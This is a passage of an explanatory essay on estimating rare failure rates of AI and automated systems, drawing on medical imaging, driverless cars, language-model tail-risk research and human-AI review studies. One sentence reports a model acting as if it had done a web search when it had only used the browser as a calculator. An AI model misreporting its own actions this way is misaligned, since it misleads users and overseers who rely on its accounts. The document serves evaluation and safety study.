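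A human reviewer is also a kind of second version. Multiplying the machine's failure rate by the reviewer's is valid only if the reviewer is as good on the cases that defeat the machine as on any others. In that case, if the machine makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 cases and the reviewer misses one mistake in 100, one case in 10 million will end badly. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even unrelated versions tend to fail together because some inputs are harder for all of them. Suppose 1% of cases are hard, and the machine and the reviewer each get half of the hard cases wrong and all of the others right. Each then fails on 0.5% of cases. If their failures were independent across all cases, both would fail on one case in 40,000. But even if their failures are independent within the hard cases, both fail on a quarter of those, which is one case in 400 overall.

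The limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who attributed a fixed limit to them.

### Using what is already known

So far, the tester has known only the system's test results. In a Bayesian analysis, the tester starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate based on other evidence, such as how engineers designed the system. The tester then updates those probabilities as test results come in.

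If the prior represents almost complete ignorance, the result is about as discouraging as the rule of three. Littlewood and Strigini show that after t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is t / (t + s). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 and a 90% chance of surviving another 111. Someone who wants to expect a million hours without a failure after testing for only 1,000 must have expected about that many before the test.

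A good development method is an obvious source for the belief. But if the method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all ten of its previous uses, and there is no other evidence about it, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next system will not be reliable enough. This calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar software projects are.

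A moderately strong prior can still be useful, because testing is good at ruling out high failure rates. Suppose engineers are 80% sure that a system is free of a certain dangerous fault, and think the fault, if present, would cause a failure once in 100,000 cases. After 300,000 cases without a failure, the chance that the fault is present falls from 20% to about 1%. But if the fault would cause a failure only once in 10 million cases, the same test lowers the chance only to 19.5%.

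*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, defends this approach for driverless cars, arguing that nobody would develop one without precautions that support some confidence before it drives. The post describes how Kalra and Paddock's problem can be reworked to estimate how much driving adds to that earlier confidence. Strong claims remain hard to prove, and the final confidence still depends heavily on the initial confidence.

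### Counting smaller failures

Crashes are much more common than deaths, so measuring their rate takes less driving. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested using crashes in place of deaths, arguing that driverless cars would still have seat belts and airbags, which stop many crashes from becoming fatal. By his reading of RAND's graph, a million crash-free miles would show that driverless cars crash no more often than human drivers, and 100 cars could cover that distance in a year at 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016) replied that the cars would have to face the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers.

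The method also assumes that the new system's crashes are about as deadly as the old system's. In the 2013 figures, there was about one death per 174 reported crashes. A driverless car that crashed half as often, but in crashes three times as deadly, would kill 50% more people. If it avoided scrapes in car parks but sometimes failed to detect a pedestrian when driving fast, its low crash count could be very misleading.

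Near misses have the same weakness, and they are also hard to interpret when deciding whether to remove reviewers, because their significance depends on what prevented the harm. Suppose a hospital's automated prescribing system has proposed 200 dangerous doses and no patient has come to harm. The record is reassuring if a later step in the process would have stopped those doses anyway, but if the reviewers stopped them, similar doses can be expected to injure patients once the reviewers leave.

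### Making failures common on purpose

Stress tests concentrate on difficult conditions, so they find faults quickly. Littlewood and Strigini considered them more useful for debugging than for measuring reliability, because a failure count from unusual conditions isn't a failure rate in normal use. It can be converted into one if we know how common the conditions are. Suppose one trip in 1,000 is on a snowy night, and a car completes 3,000 simulated snowy nights without a failure. Its failure rate on such nights is then below one in 1,000, so snowy nights add less than one failure per million trips overall. This estimate covers only the conditions that someone thought to simulate. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that much of the doubt was now about whether the simulation, and the program that judges the results, could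 be trusted.

*Importance sampling* is a more exact version of the same idea. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used it to measure how often language models give harmful answers. They altered each model to give harmful answers more often, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. For example, if the altered model produces a certain harmful answer once in 10 samples and the original model produces it once in 10,000, each instance counts as a thousandth. In 500 samples, the altered model would produce about 50 instances, and 50 × 0.001 / 500 gives the original rate of one in 10,000. Counting harmful answers from the original model directly took 10 to 20 times as many samples.

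The estimate can be far too low if the altered model rarely fails in one of the ways the original does. Each estimate also covers only one request, and Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Asking each question only once can also miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

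Reichherzer and colleagues studied failures that developers had already tried to train out of a model. In their main example, a model writes code to compare two secret passwords, and it fails if it uses a simple comparison whose running time can leak information about the secret. Neither the original model nor the retrained one usually failed in 2,000 runs, so the runs could not show whether the training had helped. Their method reverses the change that training made to the model's word probabilities and continues in the same direction until the failure is common enough to count. It then estimates the rate in the real model, either by weighting the failures or by extrapolating the trend. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. For rates down to about one in 100,000, the method needed around 1,000 labelled runs, while direct counting can take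 hundreds of thousands.

To do this, an evaluator needs both versions of the model and their full word probabilities, which outsiders rarely have for commercial systems. Someone also has to specify the failure in advance.

Outsiders can use a stepwise method instead. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. In simplified form, they found the prompts that gave the longest tenth of answers, generated similar prompts, kept the longest tenth of the new answers, and repeated the process. Three such steps reach an event with a probability of one in 1,000. The researchers needed as few as 200 evaluations, but they drew the prompts from an artificial distribution and warn that the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

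Such estimates are also hard to check. If an event happens once in a million cases, an estimate of zero is off by only one in a million, but it is useless. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) therefore proposes scoring rules for very small probabilities, such as those between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

### Forecasting from the worst cases so far

Researchers can also extrapolate from the riskiest cases in a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each request in a test set, they measured the probability p that the model would produce a harmful output, even if it nearly always refused. They converted p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a nearly straight line as the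 score rises through the top of its range. They fitted that line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict the score of the riskiest request in a much larger set.

Misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the riskiest of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, the share was 72% and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The forecasts covered sets of requests at most 1,000 times the size of the test set, and the requests in both came from the same source.

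Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested forecasts of misbehaviour against real use at OpenAI. They had a new model write the next reply in conversations users had held with an earlier model, and counted several kinds of misbehaviour. They then compared these rates with the rates after release. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

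Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4, the newest model, was too low by a factor of 21. They predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments. Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, although they were usually more accurate for rates that changed by at least half.

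Whether errors of this size matter depends on how close the estimate is to the break-even rate. If the estimated catastrophe rate is one in 200 million and the break-even rate is one in 20 million, an error by a factor of three wouldn't change the decision, but an error by a factor of 21 could reverse it. Most of the checks involved failures far more common than one in 20 million. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10%.

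### Updates and changed conditions

A test record applies only to the version of the system that produced it. If a system makes a million decisions a month and its developer updates it every month, no version ever has a record of more than a million decisions. Taken alone, even a month without failures shows only that the failure rate is below about one in 330,000.

Discarding the whole record after every small change would be excessive, since most of the system is unchanged. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. Suppose developers are 99% sure that an update is harmless, and that a new fault, if there is one, would cause a catastrophe once in 1,000 decisions. On average, the update adds one catastrophe per 100,000 decisions, 200 times the break-even rate of one in 20 million. A fault that frequent would soon become apparent, though, so about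 5,300 catastrophe-free decisions would bring the added risk down to break-even. If the possible fault would cause a catastrophe only once in 100,000 decisions, it would take about 69,000 catastrophe-free decisions. Both numbers are far smaller than 60 million, but they depend on the developers' 99% confidence being justified.

Even if the software stays the same, the record can also become a poor guide to future failures because of *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it handles in use. Suppose a car fails once in 1,000 trips on ice and once in 100 million other trips. If one test trip in 100,000 was on ice, the car's overall failure rate in testing was one in 50 million. In a town where 1% of trips are on ice, the rate is about one in 100,000, or 500 times as high.

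Such shifts happen in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour varied more while a model was in use than between one model and the next, although changes to the model's instructions may partly explain this. Their method relies on old conversations, so it can miss failures that arise only when a new model has tools its predecessor lacked.

### How well are human failure rates known?

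Data on how often people fail may be no better than data on the system that would replace them. Driving deaths are an exception, because there are tens of thousands a year and police and hospitals record nearly all of them. Less serious accidents often go unreported. Kalra and Paddock use estimates of these missing cases to raise the human injury rate from 77 to 103 per 100 million miles, and the crash rate from 190 to 382. A driverless fleet that recorded every crash, however minor, and had 250 per 100 million miles would look worse than human drivers on the reported rate but better on the adjusted one. The human rate also changes over time. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

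In most other work, nobody keeps a comparable count. A doctor who reads 10,000 scans a year for 30 years without a known catastrophe has shown only that her catastrophe rate is below about one in 100,000, and she may never hear about some of the patients she failed. Pooling many doctors' records gives a larger sample, but the result is an average over people who may differ a lot in skill and tiredness.

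An organisation that requires 60 million decisions without an error from a machine, but accepts 300,000 from a person, is holding the machine to a standard that no person has met. The machine's task is much easier where people fail often. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, where the known human failure rate was high enough that a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk. If surgeons make a certain fatal error in one operation in 500, about 1,500 operations without that error would be enough to show that the robot makes it less often.

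Planting errors among reviewers' cases allows a much smaller test of how many they catch. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, they probably catch between 30% and 50% of real ones, provided that the planted errors are about as hard to spot.

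## What an average score hides, and what a readable model reveals

Even a precisely measured failure rate is an average over different kinds of case. Suppose an automated system, A, is right on 99.5% of common cases but only 50% of rare ones. An arrangement with a human in the loop, H, is right on 98.6% of common cases and 95% of rare ones. In 10,000 cases, they would make roughly these errors:

| Rare cases | A: common errors | A: rare errors | A: accuracy | H: common errors | H: rare errors | H: accuracy |
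|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 50 | 50 | 99.0% | 139 | 5 | 98.6% |
| 500 (5%) | 48 | 250 | 97.0% | 133 | 25 | 98.4% |

When 1% of cases are rare, A is more accurate but fails on ten times as many of the rare cases as H. When 5% are rare, H is more accurate, although neither arrangement has changed. H becomes more accurate than A once just under 2% of cases are rare, so two hospitals with different patients could test both honestly and reach opposite conclusions.

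In the 1% example, choosing H means accepting 89 more errors on common cases to avoid 45 on rare ones. If review is free, H is better whenever an error on a rare case does more than about twice as much harm as one on a common case. A small test would give only a rough estimate of A's failure rate on rare cases. A thousand random cases would include about ten rare ones, and if A failed on five of those, the true rate could be from about 19% to 81%. Testers who could recognise rare cases could collect a few hundred and measure the rate much more precisely, but often nobody knows which cases those are.

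### Hidden groups in medical images

A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour. If nobody has labelled the kinds separately, a model can do badly on one of them without anyone noticing. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this problem *hidden stratification*.

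One of the audited models looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, was 0.87. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test had drains, the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The model was worse at finding untreated cases, which can be fatal.

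A second model detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 in a less common position. These figures imply that it missed about 12 fractures, about seven of them in the less common position.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues didn't test whether people would do better on these images, but they point out that human experts put a lot of effort into learning to recognise rare and dangerous variants. A radiologist knows that a drain means somebody has already found the problem, so a human reviewer would probably help with collapsed lungs. A reviewer may help less with subtle fractures, which are likely to be hard for people too.

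Some gaps also matter much less than they seem to. A model for detecting abnormalities in limb X-rays had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for worn joints. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this gap was clinically unimportant, and suspected that radiologists often don't bother to record worn joints, which would make the labels unreliable.

Experts can list the important kinds of case in advance, but then they find only what they thought of, and if they look through a model's errors instead, they may not spot the pattern. Software can group similar images and compare the groups' error rates. On the chest X-rays, a simple version of this method found one group with many errors, in which 17% of the collapsed lungs had drains, and one with few errors, in which 84% did. It found nothing useful on the limb X-rays.

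In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tried a more elaborate version on a model that detects enlarged hearts. They kept 22,281 of 223,228 chest X-rays for the test. The model's accuracy was 87% overall and between 80% and 94% in groups that the records already identified, such as age bands and types of X-ray. The software then sorted the images into 15 new groups, in which accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% and sensitivity (the share of enlarged hearts that the model detected) from 10% to 98%.

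Part of that range comes from the method. The share of patients with enlarged hearts varied from 8% to 61% across the groups, which affects accuracy by itself, and the software used the model's own predictions to form the groups. In the group with 61% accuracy, the model reported an enlarged heart for almost everyone, so it caught nearly all the real cases but cleared only 2% of the patients without enlarged hearts. This was the only group whose AUC differed significantly from that of the other patients.

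Other differences are harder to dismiss. Two of the groups contained unusually many patients with tubes or other devices. The model caught 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other, and Bissoto and colleagues couldn't find out why, even though their records covered more than 80 characteristics. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) explains that such puzzles arise because clinically important failures don't always correspond to the information developers have.

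Accuracy can even mislead about which known groups a model serves badly. The model's accuracy for Black patients was 83%, four points below the average, yet it caught 60% of their enlarged hearts, compared with 47% for all patients. Buyers of medical AI often can't make such comparisons. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of devices approved by the American regulator, the FDA, in which fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% with results by age group.

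*meval* (2025), which presents software for checking a model's performance across patient groups, explains that comparing groups takes more cases than comparing models, because two models can read the same patients' scans but two groups contain different patients. An auditor who checks enough groups will also find gaps that aren't real. If a model works equally well for 100 groups, about five will still look different at the usual 5% significance level.

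The effort can be worthwhile, because an organisation that can recognise a group of cases A handles poorly doesn't have to use the same system for every case. In the opening example with 100 rare cases, A could decide the common cases and H the rare ones. Together they would make about 55 errors, compared with 100 for A alone and 144 for H alone, and people would have to review only 1% of cases.

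### Equal scores, different models

Even a thorough audit applies only to the model the auditors tested. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that the same training process can produce models that score equally well in tests but behave differently elsewhere. They call this *underspecification* because the training data and the test don't determine which of these models the process produces.

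Researchers trained 50 image-recognition models on the same pictures in the same way, changing only the random seed, which determines the random numbers used in training. On the standard test, the models were right 75.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much they varied) of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's score on the standard test was little or no guide to its accuracy on the pixelated pictures.

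Models with equal scores also made different mistakes. On average, two of them disagreed on 16% of the standard pictures and 51% of a set that showed familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. A much larger model, which had first learned from about 300 million images, was more accurate, but its versions still disagreed on 6% of the standard pictures and 25% of the unusual ones.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The researchers also trained ten versions of a model that identifies skin conditions. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could explain most of this. The variation looked systematic for only one skin type, and they describe that result as exploratory.

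A hospital that replaces its model with a retrained version of equal accuracy may therefore get different failures on its next new camera. One inexpensive safeguard against underspecification is to run several versions and send a case to a person when they disagree, but this would help only with faults that differ between versions. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Because the ink predicted cancer in the training pictures, retraining with a new random seed would probably produce the same fault, and all the versions would agree.

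### A thousand people and a thousand copies

A fault shared by every copy of a model affects when failures happen as well as how many there are. Suppose 1,000 people each handle one case a day and independently fail 1% of the time. They average ten failures a day, with between 4 and 16 on about 19 days in 20. Now suppose 1,000 copies of one model do the same work and fail only when a shared fault makes them all fail, which happens on average one day in 100. In this extreme case of common-mode failure, the copies also average ten failures a day, but the failures come in batches of 1,000.

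In a 100-day trial, the people would fail about 1,000 times. The copies would have a 37% chance of not failing at all, in which case the organisation might well conclude that they were perfect.

If every failure does the same harm whenever it happens, the two arrangements are equally bad in the long run. But organisations can often cope with a few failures at a time. Suppose a hospital group can correct up to 50 failures a day before any patient is harmed. The people would almost never exceed that limit, while the copies would exceed it by 950 on each bad day, an average of 9.5 harmful failures a day across all days.

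Copies also have an advantage, because one person can stop them all. If cases arrive one after another and somebody shuts the system down after the first 20 failures, the copies average 0.2 failures a day, far fewer than the people. This works only if somebody can see the failures and safely interrupt the work.

Human reviewers could raise the alarm even if they rarely noticed the fault. Suppose each of the 1,000 copies has a reviewer with a 1% chance of noticing it. If reviewers can only correct their own cases, they will prevent about ten of the 1,000 failures. If any one of them can have the whole system stopped, it will stop after about 100 cases on average, which prevents about 900 failures. An organisation that pays for case-by-case review but gives reviewers no way to report a pattern loses most of the value of review against this kind of fault.

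Real people and real copies are less extreme. Doctors who follow the same mistaken guideline make the same errors, and copies that receive different cases may not all encounter the conditions that trigger a fault. Reviewers may also all miss a fault for the same reason, perhaps because the wrong answers look plausible. Still, any organisation that replaces many separate judgements with one model takes on some of this risk, whether the model reads scans or drives a fleet of cars.

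### The pneumonia model

People found the faults described so far by testing and auditing a model's answers. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known medical case in which people found a fault by reading the model itself.

In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one set of patients, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about a patient a weight and adds up the results. On another set, the networks' AUC was about 0.02 higher.

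The project was also testing a program that was less accurate than the networks but produced if-then rules anyone could read. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The team asked the project's doctors about it, according to Caruana's account in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

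The records showed how likely patients were to die after the care they had received, but the project's aim was to identify who would be in danger without that care. A model that treated asthma as protective could have recommended sending home some of the patients who most needed hospital care.

More testing on the same records would not have exposed the problem. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die after intensive care, but 20% would die if they stayed at home. A model that puts their risk at 5% matches the records, and raising that figure to 20% would lower its measured accuracy. A trial in which doctors didn't see the model's predictions wouldn't reveal the fault, because they would go on sending asthma patients to intensive care. The fault would show up only when hospitals began to act on the predictions.

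The team presumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern, because a simpler program had found it in the same data, but they never showed this. They knew several ways to correct the pattern, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might contain similar faults that nobody had thought of. For example, if pregnant women also received prompt care, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project therefore chose logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but a person could find the weight for asthma and change it.

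Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, with a newer kind of *interpretable model*, meaning one whose own calculation a person can read and check. For each fact about a patient, such as age or temperature, a graph shows how many points it adds to or subtracts from the patient's risk score. Ten more graphs cover pairs of facts. The model adds all the points to a baseline and converts the total, t, into a probability of death:

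probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

A total of about −2.2 means a risk of 10%, roughly the average for these patients. A fever above 41.5°C adds a point or more, which would raise that risk to at least 23%.

The new model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two opaque methods. Its graph for asthma made the pattern easy to see, and an expert could delete or redraw the graph. Two other graphs showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps also because those patients received earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s project had not recognised either pattern, although it also had readable models. Someone still has to read the model and know enough to notice a fault. Almost anyone would find the asthma rule odd, but they might miss a subtler fault.

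Doctors approving each decision might also have caught the asthma error, because they already knew asthma was dangerous, but they would have been less likely to catch a false pattern they had no reason to doubt.

Whether the pattern is a fault depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022), in slides for a talk, notes that the unrepaired model is correct for an insurer, who needs to predict deaths under the usual care. The model needs repair before anyone uses it to choose a patient's care.

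### Does accuracy require a black box?

The 1990s team gave up some accuracy to get a model they could read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin says this is usually unnecessary. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, particularly for tables of data whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure. She argues that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well on such data once it is properly prepared.

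Rudin adds that people who can read a model notice problems in their data and fix them, so the next version may be more accurate. In the pneumonia study, for example, the graph for heart rate had a strange shape. Caruana and colleagues investigated and found that no patient in the data had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the record-keepers had treated all those rates as normal and entered them as zero.

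In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO supplied data on loan applicants, and contestants were supposed to build a complicated black box and explain how it worked, according to We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) reported in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* that this model was no less accurate than the alternatives. In a 2019 article about the competition, Rudin and Joanna Radin also discussed a choice between surgeons much like Hinton's. They objected that such questions assume the accurate machine must be a black box, when a third option might be a machine that is both accurate and readable.

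The evidence from hospital records mostly supports Rudin. Caruana and colleagues also trained models on data from nearly 200,000 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The readable model's AUC was 0.783, as good as the best opaque method's and well above logistic regression's 0.752. However, this model had more than 4,000 terms. A doctor could look at the half-dozen that contributed most to one patient's score, but hardly anyone would read them all, so a fault like the asthma pattern could easily go unnoticed.

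Rudin proposes that people use a black box for high-stakes decisions only if they have shown that no interpretable model is as accurate. This rule pushes developers to try building an interpretable model, which they often don't do. But it wouldn't have protected the pneumonia patients. The neural networks were more accurate than the interpretable methods available in the 1990s, by a wide margin on one dataset, so a team that followed the rule might have been allowed to use them even if they contained an asthma fault.

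### Tested drugs and after-the-fact explanations

The philosopher Alex John London thinks that greater accuracy can be a good enough reason to use a black box model. As Hatherley and colleagues summarise his argument, doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and after half a century of use nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether the doctor can explain it. A less accurate model harms some patients, so anyone who prefers it should be able to show that it benefits patients in some other way.

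The comparison with drugs defends opaque tools well when they have passed similar tests. A drug trial measures what happens to people who take the drug, whereas the pneumonia networks had only predicted what happened to past patients, who had received whatever care their doctors chose. Many medical AI systems have had no better test. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) reports that most AI-based devices had by then reached the American market by a route that requires substantial equivalence to an existing device but usually no clinical trial. A trial of the pneumonia networks might have found the asthma fault, but possibly only after some patients had died at home.

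Another reason to accept lower accuracy, according to Hatherley and colleagues, is that doctors may ignore a tool they don't understand. Suppose doctors are right 85% of the time on their own. A black box is right 95% of the time, but they follow it in only a random 60% of cases. A readable model is right 93% of the time, and they follow it in a random 90% of cases. The doctors would then be right 91% of the time with the black box and 92.2% with the readable model. Hatherley and colleagues add that some pathologists in one study wanted software only to point out suspicious areas, and didn't mind if it was often wrong.

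This argument depends on a doctor making the decision. A fully automated system doesn't need to persuade anyone, so in the same example the black box acting alone would be right 95% of the time and would beat both arrangements. For an organisation that is considering removing its reviewers, the stronger reason to want a readable model is that the people who maintain it can find its faults before they harm patients.

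How readable a model is also affects what a reviewer can contribute. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) argues that black boxes turn computer-aided medical decisions into automated ones, because doctors can't follow the reasoning. That seems too strong, since a doctor who has examined the patient may have good reason to disagree with a prediction without knowing how the software reached it. But a reviewer who sees only the prediction and the data behind it has much less basis for disagreeing.

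An accurate black box can be kept and paired with software that explains its decisions, but the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced them. Babic and colleagues distinguish this *explainable* AI from interpretable AI. The black box still makes the decision, a second, simpler model imitates its outputs, and the explanation describes the imitation. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding". Changing a few pixels of an image can also produce a very different explanation.

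The opening example shows how such an explanation could fail. If 1% of cases are rare, a second model could match A's output on 99% of all cases and still differ from A on every rare one. Its account of A could convince a reviewer and yet be false for the rare cases, which are the ones that need review.

Babic and colleagues prefer clinical trials to compulsory explanations for most medical devices. But when a decision involves fairness, such as who receives one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they would accept a less accurate model if people could read its rules in advance.

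They also suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the output changes, which works even on a black box. The pneumonia data had 46 facts per patient. The 1990s team could have given the networks the same patient with and without asthma, then with and without each of the other conditions, and looked for surprising answers. This would probably have exposed the asthma fault if the networks had it. But varying one fact at a time can miss a fault that appears only when several facts occur together. Testing combinations is harder, since 46 facts make 1,035 pairs and many more groups of three.

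### Language models

Much of this dispute concerns tables with meaningful columns. Interpretability is harder to achieve with images. Rudin and Radin point to image-recognition networks that researchers have made more interpretable without losing much accuracy, while Babic and colleagues think that insisting on interpretable models in medicine would mean giving up deep learning and its benefits. Large language models are harder still to interpret. They process text using billions of internal numbers, and nobody can look up a single number to see how the model treats asthma. Nobody has built a fully readable model that can summarise a contract or answer a patient's letter nearly as well, so Rudin's rule would usually permit a black box for such work.

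The hidden failures also occur in language models. D'Amour and colleagues trained five versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, and adapted each to particular tasks 20 times with different random seeds. The versions differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes, for instance when working out whom a pronoun referred to. BERT is tiny by current standards, with 340 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers), so the effect may be larger or smaller in today's models. But a buyer of a current model usually receives a single version and can't find out how others from the same training process would have behaved.

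Groups are harder to define in text than in hospital records. Angell and colleagues' results on innocent rewording suggest that a weak group may be as narrow as one phrasing of a question. An auditor can still change one detail of a request and compare the answers, but has no list of 46 facts to work through. Common-mode failures may also spread more widely, because many organisations use the same few models. A bank that sends doubtful cases to a second supplier gains little if both suppliers' products run on the same model.

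Babic and colleagues' warning also applies to the reasons a language model can write for its answer. The model generates these reasons the same way as the rest of its text, so they may not describe the calculation that produced the answer. A reviewer can still judge whether they are good reasons for this decision, but they are weaker evidence of how the model would decide the next case.

Some organisations could use a readable model for the decision itself. A lender might use a language model to extract an applicant's income, debts and payment history from documents, and then use a short, readable model to decide on the loan. Staff could compare the extracted figures with the documents, and auditors could read the lending rules. The language model might still misread a payslip, but staff could find the reason for any refusal in the extracted figures and the lending rules.

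That option isn't available when the important information won't fit in a table, as with a patient's description of a strange pain. People then have to judge the output. In an interview with AIhub, an advocate of simpler models accepted black boxes where a human can verify or correct the output afterwards. A reviewer can easily correct a wrong income figure if the payslip is on the same screen, but a plausible diagnosis is much harder to verify, and a reviewer who could do so reliably might not have needed the model.

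## Experiments comparing people, machines and the two together

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which experts and statistical formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. He found that the formulas usually did at least as well as the experts. William Grove and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a much larger review in 2000.

Meehl also described an exception. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should overrule it. A "broken leg" has come to mean any decisive fact about one case that the formula leaves out. But people who are free to overrule a formula often do so without such a fact. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that people usually predict better with a good algorithm's help than without it, but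 still worse than the algorithm alone.

### The average result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for this pattern in recent AI by pooling 106 experiments from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

The researchers tested whether people did better with AI than without it, which they call *augmentation*, and whether people with AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone, which they call *synergy*. If the law requires a person to decide, augmentation is the relevant measure. An organisation that is free to remove the people needs to know about synergy, because without it, either the people or the AI alone would have done at least as well as the two together.

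The experiments used different scoring systems, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common scale called *Hedges' g*. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it is

g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means that people with AI scored 2.3 points lower. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

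Across 370 results, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because some of the better performer's lead in an experiment may be due to luck, and an organisation has to choose before it knows how each will perform.

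The average also combines two opposite effects. Adding people lowered performance when the AI alone was better than people alone (g = −0.54), but the combination beat both when people alone were better (g = 0.46). In one set of experiments, the design and the AI's accuracy stayed the same while the task changed. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

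Two popular remedies, showing people the AI's confidence and explaining its answer, made no significant difference to synergy. Synergy did depend on the type of task. It was negative (g = −0.27) when people chose from a fixed set of options, as reviewers who approve or reject a decision do. It was positive (g = 0.19) when they created something, such as a text or an image, but that result rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance.

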